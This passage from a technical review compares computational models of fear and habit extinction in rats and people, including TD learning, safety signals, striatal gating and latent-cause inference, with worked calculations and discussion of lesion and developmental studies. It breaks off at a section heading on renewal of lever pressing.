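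To model spontaneous recovery, Paskewitz and colleagues let only the negative values fade with time, which they call decay of inhibition. In one of their simulations, a negative value shrinks by 0.2% per time step. After 250 steps, B's value has gone from −0.5 to −0.30, and the tone produces an expectation of 0.20 in B. After 1,000 steps, it produces 0.43. The expectation can approach 0.5 but never pass it, because the tone has lost the other half of its value. This agrees with Dunsmoor and colleagues, who judge that recovery is rarely complete.

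Evidence from outside extinction is relevant here too. In 1978 Hendersen trained rats with cues that signalled shock and a safety cue that signalled its absence, then tested them one or 35 days later. The rats feared a shock cue equally at both delays, but the safety cue reduced that fear less after 35 days than after one.

The last addition is competition for attention, in which the learner attends more to the features that best predict the outcome. Attention affects both the prediction and the speed of learning. In ordinary extinction the tone keeps predicting a shock that does not come, so attention moves from the tone to the chamber. Most of the error then changes the chamber's value, and the tone keeps most of its own. If some of the early trials still end in shock, as in gradual extinction, the tone holds attention for longer and loses more value, which reduces later recovery.

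### Whether the additions weaken the case

The central claim requires few of these parts. One context feature, a floor at zero and realistic intervals between trials are enough to produce simple renewal, reinstatement, the effect of extra shocks and the benefit of several contexts. There was already evidence that rats forget safety signals and that familiar cues gain value more slowly before anyone used these two additions to explain the return of fear, so they seem fair to include in any account of animal learning.

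The claim that a single error-correcting model explains the field's findings is weaker. Paskewitz and colleagues set the parameters by hand and tried to match only the direction of each effect, such as more fear in one group than in another. They also used different versions for different experiments. The basic model reproduces reinstatement, a version with decay reproduces spontaneous recovery, and only the largest version, which combines all the additions, reproduces gradual extinction. They report that the largest version reproduces the other results too, but do not show those simulations. A model with so many adjustable parts can easily match the direction of known results, so its failures and new predictions are more informative.

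The model fails to explain one finding about spontaneous recovery. In a 2008 experiment by Leung and Westbrook, rats went through extinction with two cues at different times, then encountered both in a single later test. They recovered more fear of the cue whose extinction was older. Decay of the chamber's inhibition cannot produce this difference, because the chamber is equally inhibitory for both cues at the test. Extinction must also leave some inhibition specific to each cue. Paskewitz and colleagues get the right result by adding a duplicate of each cue at the start of extinction, though they do not consider this a proper solution. They also consider splitting each value into a positive and a negative part and letting only the negative part decay, which would bring their model close to that of Pan and colleagues.

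### An untested prediction

If spontaneous recovery comes from a fading safety signal in B, the passage of time should matter less in a chamber where that signal was never present. The comparison needs four groups. After training and extinction in one chamber, the experimenter tests two groups there and two in another chamber, one of each pair at once and the other after a delay. With the values used above and a delay of 250 steps, the rats should expect:

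| Place of test | At once | After the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction chamber | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Another chamber | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The prediction concerns the increase in fear over time. Fear should still be greater in the other chamber at both tests. Because chambers share features, Paskewitz and colleagues expect fear to increase there too in a real experiment, but by less. A positive result would need careful interpretation, since fear that is already high after a change of place may have little room to rise, whatever the mechanism. The experimenter would have to keep fear in the other chamber well below its maximum.

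No experiment with all four groups seems to have appeared since 2022. *Replication study on the role of dopamine-dependent prefrontal reactivations* used similar materials but a different design. About 24 hours after extinction, its human participants saw the cues in the extinction context and then in a new one. Because the study tested only one delay, it cannot show whether fear grew faster in one context than in the other. The first test also gave participants ten more extinction trials before the second.

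## New states and learning gates: keeping TD learning but preventing overwriting

In the safety-signal account, part of the old value survives because a share of each negative error changes the value of the extinction chamber instead. A learner could keep nearly all of the old value by storing what it learns during extinction under a different state, or by shutting off learning soon after the reward stops. Models that do either still learn from prediction errors, but the errors change fewer of the stored values.

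### A classifier added to TD learning

In *Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal*, Redish, Jensen, Johnson and Kurth-Nelson built a TD model that can create new states. A TD component learns a value for each action in each state, and a classifier determines which state the agent is in. *Context, Learning, and Extinction* (Gershman, Blei and Niv, 2010) describes how the two components work together and where the model fails.

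At each step, the agent observes the context, the cue, any reward and the time since the last reward. Every state has a prototype, a typical set of these observations. If the current observation matches a prototype closely enough, the agent uses and updates the values stored for that state. If it matches none, the classifier creates a new state whose values start at zero.

The agent also keeps a running average of its negative prediction errors. When expected rewards repeatedly fail to arrive, this average grows and raises the agent's attention to the cues. The agent then starts to take into account differences it previously ignored, until the old prototype no longer matches the current cues.

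A simplified version shows the timing. Suppose the match equals exp(−attention × difference), so that identical observations score 1, and the classifier creates a new state when the match drops below 0.5. Attention is 1 plus the running average, which moves a fifth of the way towards the size of each new error. An agent has learned in Context A that pressing a lever is worth 1. It moves to Context B, which differs from A by 0.5, and the food stops. With α = 0.1:

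| Missing rewards | Running average of negative errors | Match to old state | Old value of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

After the third missing reward, the agent treats B as a new state. Further missing rewards no longer affect the old value, which stays at 0.73 until the agent returns to A. If the food had continued in B, there would have been no negative errors, and the agent would have kept pressing under the old state.

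Redish and colleagues use this mechanism to explain ABA renewal. By the end of extinction, the agent has one state for context A, where pressing earned food, and another for context B, where it did not. When the agent returns to A, the surroundings match the first state's prototype again, so the agent uses that state's old value and presses again.

### Lowering a value or splitting a state

In this model, a negative error can lower the value of an action or help to split one state into two. Redish and colleagues argue that the speed of relapse shows which has happened. Relapse should be faster after a split because the agent only has to recognize the old situation, rather than discover the rewarded action again as it would if it had unlearned the value.

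In the simplified version, each error lowers the old value, which makes the next error smaller, so the running average peaks at 0.54 after six missing rewards and then declines. If B differed from A by only 0.4, the match would never fall below 0.54. The agent would keep treating B as the old state however long extinction lasted, and would eventually unlearn the value completely.

A slower learner is more likely to split the state, because its errors stay large for longer. With α = 0.01 and the same difference of 0.4, the agent creates a new state after seven missing rewards, when the old value is still 0.93. A low learning rate therefore protects the old value both by reducing how much each error lowers it and by making a split more likely.

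Rapid relapse is good evidence that some learning survived, but weaker evidence that the learner formed a new state. A cue whose value has fallen just below a response threshold can also regain its effect after one reward. In the model Jeong and colleagues use, responding can fall because the learner lowers its estimate of how often the outcome comes or how large it is, while still remembering which cue came before the outcome. Renewal without any reward rules out the threshold explanation, but the safety-signal account also predicts such renewal.

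### Responding in a new place

Gershman and colleagues point out that the model cannot produce ABC or AAB renewal because its new states start with a value of zero. An agent that enters an unfamiliar third chamber creates a state in which pressing has no value, so it has no reason to press. But Bouton, Todd and colleagues found that rats whose pressing was trained and extinguished in one chamber pressed more when moved to another.

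Gershman and colleagues suggest starting each new state at the value the animal would expect before any experience there. If that value is 0.5, the agent expects some reward in the third chamber and responds. This repair is easy, but the starting value then needs justification. Their simulations use a neutral expectation of 50%, so responding begins at 50% before any training. They acknowledge that a lower starting expectation may suit some experiments better.

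### Latent inhibition

The model's reliance on negative errors causes a different problem when the order of extinction is reversed. If an animal hears a tone many times with no outcome before the tone is paired with food or shock, it learns the pairing more slowly than an animal new to the tone. This effect, called latent inhibition, shrinks when the pairings take place in a different context from the earlier exposure.

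A model could explain the effect of context on latent inhibition by assigning the exposures to the tone alone to one state and the pairings to another. But the first food or shock after the tone produces a positive error, and Redish and colleagues' model is unlikely to create new states when errors are positive. It therefore wrongly predicts that a change of context will make no difference, a problem Redish and colleagues noticed themselves. Gershman and colleagues add in a note that the model can produce latent inhibition if negative errors only weakly influence the classifier, but this would remove much of what distinguishes the model.

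Experiments on the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory of places and events, suggest that latent inhibition and renewal depend on context for the same reason. Honey and Good (1993) found that rats with hippocampal damage learned slowly about a cue they had already been exposed to, whether or not the context had changed. Ji and Maren (2005) found that damage to part of the hippocampus before training also impaired ABA renewal.

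Young rats show a similar pattern. Yap and Richardson found that rats exposed to a cue and trained with it at 18 days old learned slowly whether or not the context changed between exposure and training. When training was delayed until day 24, the speed of learning depended on whether the context changed. In their renewal experiments, fear did not return in the training chamber if rats had both training and extinction by day 17, but it did if extinction was delayed until day 22. Gershman and colleagues explain both sets of results by supposing that very young rats, like rats with hippocampal damage, cannot infer new states.

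The evidence for a shared mechanism is inconclusive, because two earlier studies found intact ABA renewal after other kinds of damage to the hippocampus or its connections. Still, the results count against a model in which only negative errors make a new state more likely. An unexpected reward can be just as good a sign that the situation has changed.

### A gate on habit learning

*Expanding the role of striatal cholinergic interneurons and the midbrain dopamine system* (Crossley, Horvitz and colleagues, 2015) presents a model that protects an old habit without creating a new state. It simulates the striatum, a brain region involved in selecting actions. The sight of a lever activates the cortex, and a learned connection from the cortex to the striatum's output neurons produces the press. Cholinergic interneurons, which are also in the striatum, fire constantly and block this connection.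 They learn to pause in rewarding surroundings, so that the sight of the lever can trigger a press.

The interneurons also control learning. A dip in dopamine weakens the habit connection only while the output neurons are active. When food stops, the first dips weaken both the habit connection and the interneurons' learned pause. Once the interneurons stop pausing, the output neurons fall silent, so the rat stops pressing and the habit connection stops weakening. *Exploring the cognitive and motor functions of the basal ganglia*, a review that covers an earlier version of the model, describes this as protection from catastrophic interference, in which new learning overwrites old.

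The model presses at random on one trial in ten, so it can earn food once food is available again. These rewards restore the pause, and the habit returns quickly because the connection survived.

Occasional rewards during extinction can weaken this protection. Woods and Bouton (2007) trained rats to press a lever for food that came about once every 32 seconds. The food then stopped for some rats, while for others it became gradually rarer until it came about once every 16 minutes. When food later became more frequent, the rats that had received occasional rewards relearned more slowly.

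Crossley and colleagues reproduced this result in a simulation. Occasional rewards kept the interneurons partly pausing, so the output neurons remained active and the habit connection weakened more than it did without rewards. The model can thus produce both fast and slow relearning. With state splitting, occasional rewards should also lead to more unlearning, because they hold down the running average of negative errors, which makes the agent more likely to stay in the old state and lower its value.

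To simulate renewal, Crossley and colleagues gave the interneurons 36 inputs, eight specific to each of three contexts and 12 common to all. Extinction in B weakens the inputs active there but leaves those specific to A almost unchanged, so the interneurons pause again in A and the habit returns. In an unfamiliar chamber, the local inputs have neither gained strength from reward nor lost it through extinction, so the interneurons pause only partly. ABC and AAB renewal are therefore weaker than ABA renewal, as in the lever-pressing experiments of Bouton, Todd and colleagues.

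The simulation also matches the course of extinction in those experiments, in which rats stopped pressing sooner when extinction took place in a new chamber rather than the training chamber. In the model, this happens because the interneurons have not yet learned to pause in the new chamber. Pavlovian fear usually does not drop immediately after a change of chamber, but Crossley and colleagues limit their model to habits and suggest that fear depends on other circuits.

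They also raised and lowered each of nine parameters by 5%, and their model still produced nearly all the patterns. Like the model of Redish and colleagues, it simulates slower extinction after unreliable reward.

### What closes the gate

In these simulations, the gate closes because expected rewards fail to come. Work with people suggests that learners also track whether reward depends on what they do. Crossley, Ashby and Maddox (2012), in *Erasing the Engram*, studied how people unlearn a skill for sorting items into categories. In a later summary, Ashby and co-workers report that people did not unlearn the skill when feedback suddenly became random, apparently because it no longer depended on their answers. They infer that some mechanism estimates this dependence and protects the skill when the dependence disappears. However, Hélie reports that feedback that remained partly valid removed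 the evidence of fast relearning in the same study.

The 2026 study *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency* measured a related signal in mice. Cholinergic interneurons release acetylcholine, so a pause in their firing should lower its level. At first, a lever press produced a burst of acetylcholine followed by a dip and a rebound. The experimenters then delivered food every 80 seconds on average without requiring a press, and withheld it for ten seconds after each press. After eight days, the mice pressed less and a press no longer produced the acetylcholine response. A lack of food cannot explain the change, because food was still arriving.

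These recordings support the idea that the signal depends on the link between action and reward. They support the rest of the gating model less well. According to the study, the striatum's output neurons induce the dip, whereas in the model the interneurons' pause allows the output neurons to fire. The disappearance of the dip also does not show that the old habit was protected.

Removing the interneurons tests the model more directly, but the available results are hard to fit to it. *Neuronal circuits and physiological roles of the basal ganglia* describes experiments in which rats learned to choose a place in a T-shaped maze. Destroying cholinergic interneurons in the dorsomedial striatum left this learning intact and improved its extinction. Under the model, extinction should be slower, because a rat without these cells would have no gate to stop it from responding.

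The location of the damage may explain the discrepancy. According to Crossley and colleagues, the dorsomedial striatum supports goal-directed actions, while habits depend on the dorsolateral striatum. A better test would be to remove the interneurons from the dorsolateral striatum after rats had formed a habit, then measure both extinction and relapse. If the gate protects habits, these rats should take longer to stop responding during extinction and then relapse less.

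### An update rule and a theory of states

TD learning is a rule for changing a value after a prediction error, and latent-cause inference is a theory of which state that value belongs to, so the two are compatible. Renewal is therefore evidence against TD learning with a single state for each cue, but not against the TD rule itself.

Gershman and colleagues, who replace the prototype classifier with Bayesian inference, make a similar point about their own model. Their learner keeps an average of the reinforcement it has received under each latent cause, and they suspect that a mechanism like TD learning could maintain these averages. The arithmetic supports them. After the nth outcome r assigned to a cause, the average changes as follows:

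new average = old average + (1/n)(r − old average)

This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule for a single cue, with a learning rate of α = 1/n that shrinks as evidence accumulates. Prediction errors might also help form the states. Alexander and Gershman (2021), in *Representation learning with reward prediction errors*, propose that dopamine prediction errors train the brain's representations of states as well as their values, and apply the idea in simulations to time, space and abstract categories.

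The two parts can also share uncertainty. The classifier of Redish and colleagues commits each observation to one state, which makes it hard to revise a judgement later. Gershman and colleagues give the example of someone who comes home to a flooded house. Rain seems the likely cause, but if the person learns that the day was hot and dry, they might conclude that fire engines sprayed the house. A learner that keeps a posterior probability for each explanation can make this revision.

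A learner of this kind could divide each TD update among its states in proportion to their posterior probabilities. The rat in the example gave the old situation a probability of 29% after one tone without shock and 4% after two. If the tone's value in that situation starts at 1 and the learning rate α is 0.1, the value falls by 0.029 on the first trial and about 0.004 on the second, then settles at about 0.97. With only one state, the same rule would reduce the value to 0.04 after 30 trials.

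## Latent-cause inference: extinction as evidence of a new situation

A learner that divides each update among situations must estimate how probable each situation is, including situations it has never met. Latent-cause models provide a way to do this. They build on a theory by Mark Bouton, which had no equations but treated extinction as new learning that leaves the old learning in place.

### Two memories of one cue

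In Bouton's 1993 retrieval theory, a rat that has had training and extinction with a tone has two memories of it, one in which the tone leads to shock and one in which it leads to nothing. Each memory is linked to the place and time in which it formed. When the tone sounds, the rat's fear depends on which memory it retrieves. Renewal and reinstatement bring back parts of the training context, which favors the shock memory. The passage of time weakens the link to the extinction context, which leads to spontaneous recovery.

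In Bouton's account, the extinction chamber indicates which meaning of the tone applies and needs no value of its own. The safety-signal account instead gives the chamber a negative value that cancels part of the tone's value. If the chamber did have a negative value, rats should be slow to learn that a new cue predicts shock there, and they should fear a cue trained elsewhere less when it is presented in the chamber. Gershman (2016), in *Context-dependent learning and causal structure*, reports that Bouton and Swartzentruber found neither effect in 1986. Polack, Laborda and Miller did find inhibition, so the evidence is mixed.

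Bouton also proposed that context matters mainly when a cue is ambiguous. A rat that has always been shocked after the tone has little need to use its surroundings to interpret the tone until extinction, when the tone occurs without the shock.

Gershman, Monfils, Norman and Niv (2017), in *The computational nature of memory modification*, identify the main gap in the theory, which is that it does not specify what makes up a context or when a new one begins. Latent-cause models fill this gap by having the learner infer the contexts. The learner groups its trials and attributes each group to a hidden cause, using the chamber as one piece of evidence among several.

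### Old causes and new ones

In the 2010 model by Gershman and colleagues, the learner assumes that a single latent cause produces everything it observes on a trial: the chamber, the tone, and the shock or its absence. Before a trial begins, the probability of each cause depends only on how many earlier trials it explains:

P(old cause k) = Nₖ/(t + c)

P(new cause) = c/(t + c)

Here t is the number of trials so far, Nₖ is the number of those trials that the learner attributes to cause k, and c is the concentration parameter. Statisticians call this rule the Chinese restaurant process, after an imagined restaurant with unlimited tables where each new customer tends to join a crowded table but occasionally starts a new one.

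Most of the simulations use c = 0.1. After attributing 20 trials to one cause, a rat gives that cause a 99.5% chance of producing the next trial and a new cause a 0.5% chance. The rat would never infer a new cause if c were 0, and would infer one on nearly every trial if c were extremely large.

Each cause has its own probabilities for the shock, the tone and the chamber. With no experience of a cause, the learner treats every possible value of a feature as equally likely. After N trials under that cause, the probability of a value that occurred on n of them is

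(n + 1)/(N + m)

where m is the number of values the feature can take. The formula has the same effect as adding one imaginary trial for each value. No probability can therefore reach zero, and a single surprising trial can never rule out an old cause completely.

### The first missing shock

Suppose a rat hears 20 tones with shock in Context A, then one tone without shock in Context B. There are two outcomes (shock or none), two cue values (tone or none) and three possible contexts. The learner multiplies the prior weight of each cause by the probability of everything it has just observed:

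| Evidence | Old cause | New cause |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 20 | 0.1 |
| No shock | 1/22 | 1/2 |
| Tone | 21/22 | 1/2 |
| Context B | 1/23 | 1/3 |
| Product | 0.0377 | 0.0083 |

The prior weights omit the divisor t + c, which is the same for both causes. The posterior probability of a new cause is 0.0083/(0.0377 + 0.0083), or about 18%.

If the shock stops in Context A instead, only the context row changes, with the old cause's entry now 21/23. This raises the old cause's product to 0.792 and lowers the posterior for a new cause to about 1%.

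The missing shock favors a new cause by a factor of 11 in either chamber. The move to B favors a new cause by a further factor of almost 8, while the familiar tone favors the old cause by a factor of about 2. Together, these factors are too small to outweigh the prior odds of 200 to 1 against a new cause, so even in B the rat still considers the old cause more likely after one trial.

### How the evidence builds up

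To see what happens over more trials, compare two explanations of the extinction phase. In one, the old cause produced every trial without shock. In the other, a single new cause produced them all. The posterior for the new cause is:

| Tones without shock | Extinction in B | Extinction in A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 42% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 80% | 0.008% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.0009% |

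In Context B, the new cause's predictions improve with each trial assigned to it. After one trial, its probability of no shock rises from 1/2 to 2/3, its probability of Context B rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and its prior weight rises from 0.1 to 1. The old cause's probability of no shock rises only from 1/22 to 2/23, because it is also based on 20 trials with shock in Context A.

In A, the old cause already predicts both the tone and the chamber, so the missing shock is the only evidence against it. That evidence doesn't outweigh the old cause's larger number of trials, and the new cause becomes less likely as extinction continues.

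A full calculation would also include mixed explanations, such as one that attributes the first trial in B to the old cause and the rest to a new one. There are about 52 trillion ways to group just 20 trials, so Gershman and colleagues approximated the posterior with a particle filter. Their program kept 3,000 hypotheses, each a complete grouping of the trials so far. On each trial, it tended to copy the hypotheses that had predicted the last observation well and drop the others. The learner can therefore remain undecided between causes, unlike the classifier of Redish and colleagues. Positive errors can also favor a new cause, as Jeong and colleagues note.

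### Averaging over causes

When the tone sounds in a test, the rat knows the chamber and the cue but not yet the outcome. It calculates how likely each cause is from what it has observed, then averages their predictions:

expected shock = Σ P(cause k) × P(shock under cause k)

Gershman and colleagues simulated 20 training trials in A and 50 extinction trials in B. If the learner has sorted these into two causes, the formulas above give:

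| Test chamber | Training cause | Extinction cause | New cause | Expected shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 5% | <1% | 0.91 |
| B | 2% | 98% | <1% | 0.04 |
| C | 47% | 52% | 1% | 0.46 |

Under the training cause, the probability of shock is still 21/22, as it was before extinction. The expected shock differs between chambers only because the rat gives this cause a different probability in each.

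In C, the probability splits almost evenly between the two causes, even though extinction had more than twice as many trials. More trials raise the prior probability of the extinction cause, but its 50 trials in B also make an appearance in C less likely under it, and the two effects nearly cancel. Gershman and colleagues suggest that the model could also assign a test in a new chamber to a cause with many more trials, but with uniform priors that cause's advantage would be small.

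The same calculation explains why rats usually still fear the tone when moved to a new chamber before extinction. After 20 trials in A, a tone in B has a 98% chance of coming from the training cause, because the only alternative is a new cause with a very low prior, so the rat's expectation of shock stays at about 0.95.

### Learning whether the context matters

In the 2010 model, the chamber always counts as evidence. Gershman later proposed that animals also learn whether to take it into account. His learner compares three hypotheses: the context is irrelevant, it determines what each cue predicts, or it adds its own value to the cue's, as in the safety-signal account.

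After training in one chamber, the first two hypotheses fit equally well, and the additive hypothesis is less likely because it needs more parameters to explain the same trials. Extinction in a second chamber is strong evidence against the first hypothesis, because the tone has now had different outcomes in the two chambers. The second hypothesis now explains the data most simply, and the simulated animal responds to the tone in the training chamber but not in the extinction chamber, which expresses Bouton's point about ambiguity mathematically.

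A 1986 experiment by Preston and colleagues supports the idea that animals learn how much context matters. One group of animals learned that two cues changed meaning between chambers, while for a second group the cues meant the same in every chamber. Both groups then learned about two new cues in one chamber. Only the first group failed to carry this learning over to another chamber.

Gershman tested all three hypotheses with 90 people recruited online, who predicted whether a food eaten at a certain restaurant would make someone sick. Sickness depended only on the food for one group and only on the restaurant for another. For a third group, each of two foods caused sickness in only one of two restaurants. On later trials with old and new foods and restaurants, each group generalized as the model predicted. The correlation between predicted and observed choices was 0.92, with no parameters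 fitted to the data.

A model with only the additive hypothesis reached a correlation of 0.88, so the overall correlation is weak evidence that people use all three hypotheses. The additive model's failure in the third group is stronger evidence. It predicted roughly the same response to every combination, whereas participants expected sickness mainly from the old food in its old restaurant.

### Extinction without a change of place

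If the shock stops in the training chamber, the 2010 model usually assigns all trials to a single cause and averages over them. After 20 trials with shock and n without, the expected probability of shock is 21/(22 + n), which falls from 0.95 before extinction to 0.50 after 20 trials without shock and 0.29 after 50. The model stores no separate value from before extinction, so this amounts to unlearning with a learning rate that shrinks over time. Gershman and colleagues report no renewal in the model when training, extinction and testing all took place in one chamber.

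Averaging also makes relearning slow. If shocks resume after 50 trials without them, ten shocks raise the expected probability of shock only to 0.38, whereas ten shocks raise an inexperienced learner's estimate to 0.92. This agrees with the cases of slow relearning in Bouton's review, but it can't explain why one group of mice in the experiment by Jeong and colleagues relearned within a few trials.

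The model has a related problem with unreliable reward. If the outcome came on only half of the 20 training trials, its expected probability after n missing outcomes is 11/(22 + n). After ten missing outcomes, this is 0.34, compared with 0.66 after fully reliable training. The model therefore predicts less responding after unreliable reward, but animals persist longer. Gershman and colleagues could produce the correct result only by adding a feature that differed between training and extinction. This feature could represent the recent rate of reward.

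### A separate value for each cause

In the 2017 model, the learner can more easily infer a new cause without a change of place. Each cause has its own value for the tone, and the learner expects outcomes to follow a bell curve of fixed width around that value. After regular shocks, a missing shock can therefore be almost impossible under the old cause, whereas in the 2010 model its probability under the old cause was always 1 in 22.

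The model also counts recent trials more heavily than old ones. A trial adds 1 to the prior weight of its cause after one time step, 1/2 after two steps, 1/3 after three, and so on. A new cause still has a weight of c.

Suppose a rat hears 20 tones, each paired with shock, one time step apart, and the tone's value reaches 1. Together these trials have a weight of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6. With c = 0.1, the prior odds against a new cause are 36 to 1, down from 200 to 1 in the 2010 model. The next tone comes without shock. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.3, the absence of shock is about 260 times as probable under a new cause with a value of 0 as under the old one. The posterior probability of a new cause is then 88%, even though the rat has not left the chamber.

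The result depends heavily on how much the learner expects outcomes to vary. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the posterior probability of a new cause would be only 17%, and most of the error would change the old value. Whether extinction is unlearning in the 2017 model therefore depends on the model's settings as well as on the experiment.

Each cause's value changes by the Rescorla-Wagner rule, scaled by the posterior probability of that cause:

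wₖ ← wₖ + αqₖ(r − wₖ)

Here wₖ is the tone's value under cause k, and qₖ is the posterior probability of that cause. If c = 0, there is only one cause, so q is always 1 and the rule is the original Rescorla-Wagner rule.

The posterior depends on the values, and the changes in value depend on the posterior. The learner therefore alternates between the two calculations, up to three times between trials. With α = 0.1 and the settings above, suppose a tone worth 0.8 sounds without shock:

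| Round | Posterior of old cause | Old value after update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 59% | 0.71 |
| 3 | 68% | 0.67 |

Lowering the old cause's value makes the missing shock less surprising under that cause. The old cause then becomes more probable, so the next round lowers its value further. Gershman, Monfils and colleagues use this loop to explain why retrieving a memory shortly before extinction might make its value easier to change.

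If the tone's value was 1, the learner is more likely to attribute the first missing shock to a new cause. When the next tone comes one step later, the new cause has a prior weight of 1, compared with about 2.6 for the old cause. If the shock is missing again, the old cause's posterior probability drops below 2%, and its value barely changes.

To keep the calculation manageable, the 2017 model assigns each past trial to its single most probable cause and does not reconsider that assignment. The learner can be uncertain about the current trial but, unlike in the 2010 model, cannot reinterpret earlier trials in light of later evidence.

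### Why medium-sized errors change the old value most

A prediction error has two effects in this model. A larger error gives the old value more to correct, but it also makes the old cause less probable. The change in the old value is the learning rate times the product of the error and the posterior. For a single update after a missing shock, with the same settings as before:

| Old value, equal to the error | Posterior of old cause | Drop in old value |
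|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97% | 0.019 |
| 0.4 | 94% | 0.037 |
| 0.6 | 83% | 0.050 |
| 0.8 | 51% | 0.041 |
| 1.0 | 12% | 0.012 |

The old value changes most when the error is about 0.6. A smaller error leaves little to correct, and a larger one makes the learner infer a new cause instead of revising the old value. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the largest error would always produce the largest change. A learner completely confident of a reward may therefore unlearn less from its absence than one that was only fairly confident.

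Boeltzig, Siestrup and colleagues (2026), in *To update or to separate*, looked for different brain responses to updating an existing memory and forming a separate one. Participants encountered dialogues that either stayed on one topic or changed topic unexpectedly, a change that should lead people to infer a new cause. All prediction errors engaged a common network of brain regions, but updating also involved regions along the middle of the frontal lobes. This supports a distinction between updating and separation in human memory. The study did not test the predicted peak at medium-sized errors, which would require several sizes of error.

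### Time and incomplete recovery

The 2010 model does not represent time, so it cannot produce spontaneous recovery. In the 2017 model, recovery results from the way each trial's weight declines with its age.

Suppose a rat has 20 training trials, 20 extinction trials a day later, and a test after a further delay. Treat each session as a single moment and measure time in days, with c = 0.1. One day after extinction, the extinction cause has a weight of 20/1 = 20 and the training cause has 20/2 = 10. After a week, the weights are 20/7 and 20/8, which are nearly equal. The prior probabilities are:

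| Delay after extinction | Training cause | Extinction cause | New cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4% | 96% | <1% |
| 1 day | 33% | 66% | <1% |
| 1 week | 46% | 52% | 2% |
| 1 month | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| 1 year | 26% | 26% | 48% |

If the tone has a value of 1 under the training cause and 0 under the others, and fits all three causes equally well, the expected shock equals the number in the training column. Fear increases over the first week although no stored value changes. It remains below half its original level because extinction is always more recent than training.

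This result depends on each trial's weight declining as 1/time. If each trial instead lost half its weight every day, both sessions would lose weight in the same proportion. The extinction cause would then stay twice as probable as the training cause at every delay, and there would be no spontaneous recovery. Gershman, Monfils and colleagues justify using 1/time, which is a power law, by pointing out that forgetting follows a power law in many domains.

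They conclude that the training cause can never become more probable than the extinction cause. But by their own formula, this holds only if extinction had at least as many trials as training. With 40 training trials and 20 extinction trials, the training cause would have twice the weight of the extinction cause after a long delay. Recovery would still be incomplete, but it could exceed half. With three training trials and 30 extinction trials, the training cause could never have more than 9% of the weight.

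*The computational nature of memory modification* cites three reports of seemingly complete recovery, including Quirk's, and acknowledges that the theory cannot explain them. It is unclear how common such cases are.

After very long delays, the old causes lose so much weight that a new one becomes likely, and fear declines again. Gershman, Monfils and colleagues found such a late decline when they simulated recovery from drug-induced memory loss. The model also implies that fear declines somewhat over time even without extinction. With the numbers above, the training cause would have a prior probability of more than 99% one day after training and 85% after 35 days. Hendersen found no difference in rats' fear of a shock cue between these two delays, but his experiment could have missed a decline this small.

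### Damage to the hippocampus

Gershman and colleagues suppose that damage to the hippocampus leaves an animal unable to infer new causes, so they simulate it by setting c to 0 from the moment of the damage.

With c = 0, all trials belong to one cause, wherever they take place. After 20 training trials in A and 50 extinction trials in B, the model's predicted probability of shock is 0.29 in both chambers, so there is no renewal. This fits what Ji and Maren found after damage to the dorsal hippocampus.

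The model can also explain why a change of context did not help Honey and Good's rats to learn about a familiar cue. If a rat attributes 15 tones alone and five later pairings to a single cause, its estimated probability of shock is only 6/22, or 0.27. An intact rat that attributes the pairings in a new chamber to a new cause would estimate 6/7, or 0.86.

Other lesion studies conflict with this explanation. Wilson, Brooks and Bouton (1995) damaged the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus, and ABA renewal survived. Frohardt, Guarraci and Bouton (2000) used a toxin to destroy cells throughout the hippocampus, and renewal again survived. If inferring new causes depended only on hippocampal cells, the animals in the second study should have lost renewal.

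Ji and Maren suggested that the methods might explain the difference. They had used an electric current, which destroys both local cells and fibres passing through the area. Fornix damage destroys only the fibres, and the toxin kills only the cells. Renewal might therefore fail only when both are lost. This is possible, but it would mean that inferring new causes depends on more than the hippocampus itself.

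The review *The hippocampus as a generative model* also concludes that rats seem to need a mature, intact hippocampus to infer new causes, though it adds that some lesion results are more complicated. It distinguishes representing a latent cause from constructing one. The hippocampus might represent causes that another brain region has already inferred.

Gershman, Monfils and colleagues suggest more specifically that new neurons in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, help create new causes. Suppressing the growth of these neurons makes animals worse at telling similar contexts apart. If the suggestion is correct, this suppression should also make animals attribute events far apart in time to the same cause.

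### Renewal in young rats

To simulate young rats, Gershman and colleagues set c to 0 until the age of 22 days and to 0.1 afterwards. They compared the model with three groups in Yap and Richardson's renewal experiments:

| Age at training | Age at extinction | Age at test | ABA renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 days | 16 days | 16 days | No |
| 16 days | 17 days | 23 days | No |
| 16 days | 22 days | 23 days | Yes |

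The second group is the most informative because its rats were 23 days old at the test, the same age as the rats that showed renewal, so immaturity at the test cannot explain why they showed none. In the model, they had already averaged training and extinction into one cause, and later becoming able to infer new causes did not separate the two phases. The third group matured early enough to attribute extinction to a new cause.

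Delaying the test also made no difference to latent inhibition. In rats exposed to a cue at 18 days of age and trained with it at 19 days, changing the context did not reduce the effect, even when the test took place at 25 days.

The groups also differed in the time between phases. In the renewal experiments, extinction came one day after training in the second group and six days after it in the third. A longer gap might make the two phases easier to tell apart. Charles and colleagues found no detectable difference in renewal between gaps of one and 27 days in adult rats, but this may not hold for infants. Gershman and colleagues note that the prefrontal cortex also matures during this period, so the results do not show that the hippocampus is responsible.

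The speed of extinction would provide another test. After ten tones without shock in a new chamber, a learner with c = 0 still expects shock with a probability of 0.66, compared with about 0.08 for one that has inferred a new cause. If very young rats and rats with hippocampal damage lack renewal because they cannot form new causes, they should also lose their fear much more slowly in a new chamber than rats that can.

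## Renewal, spontaneous recovery and reinstatement as tests of the models

In plain TD learning, a cue loses all its value after enough consecutive trials without the outcome. In the safety-signal account, it keeps about half if the values of the cue and the context change at equal rates. A learner that assigns extinction trials to a new state or latent cause keeps nearly all of the old value. The models also make different predictions about what brings the response back, so each form of relapse tests them differently.

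### Renewal of lever pressing

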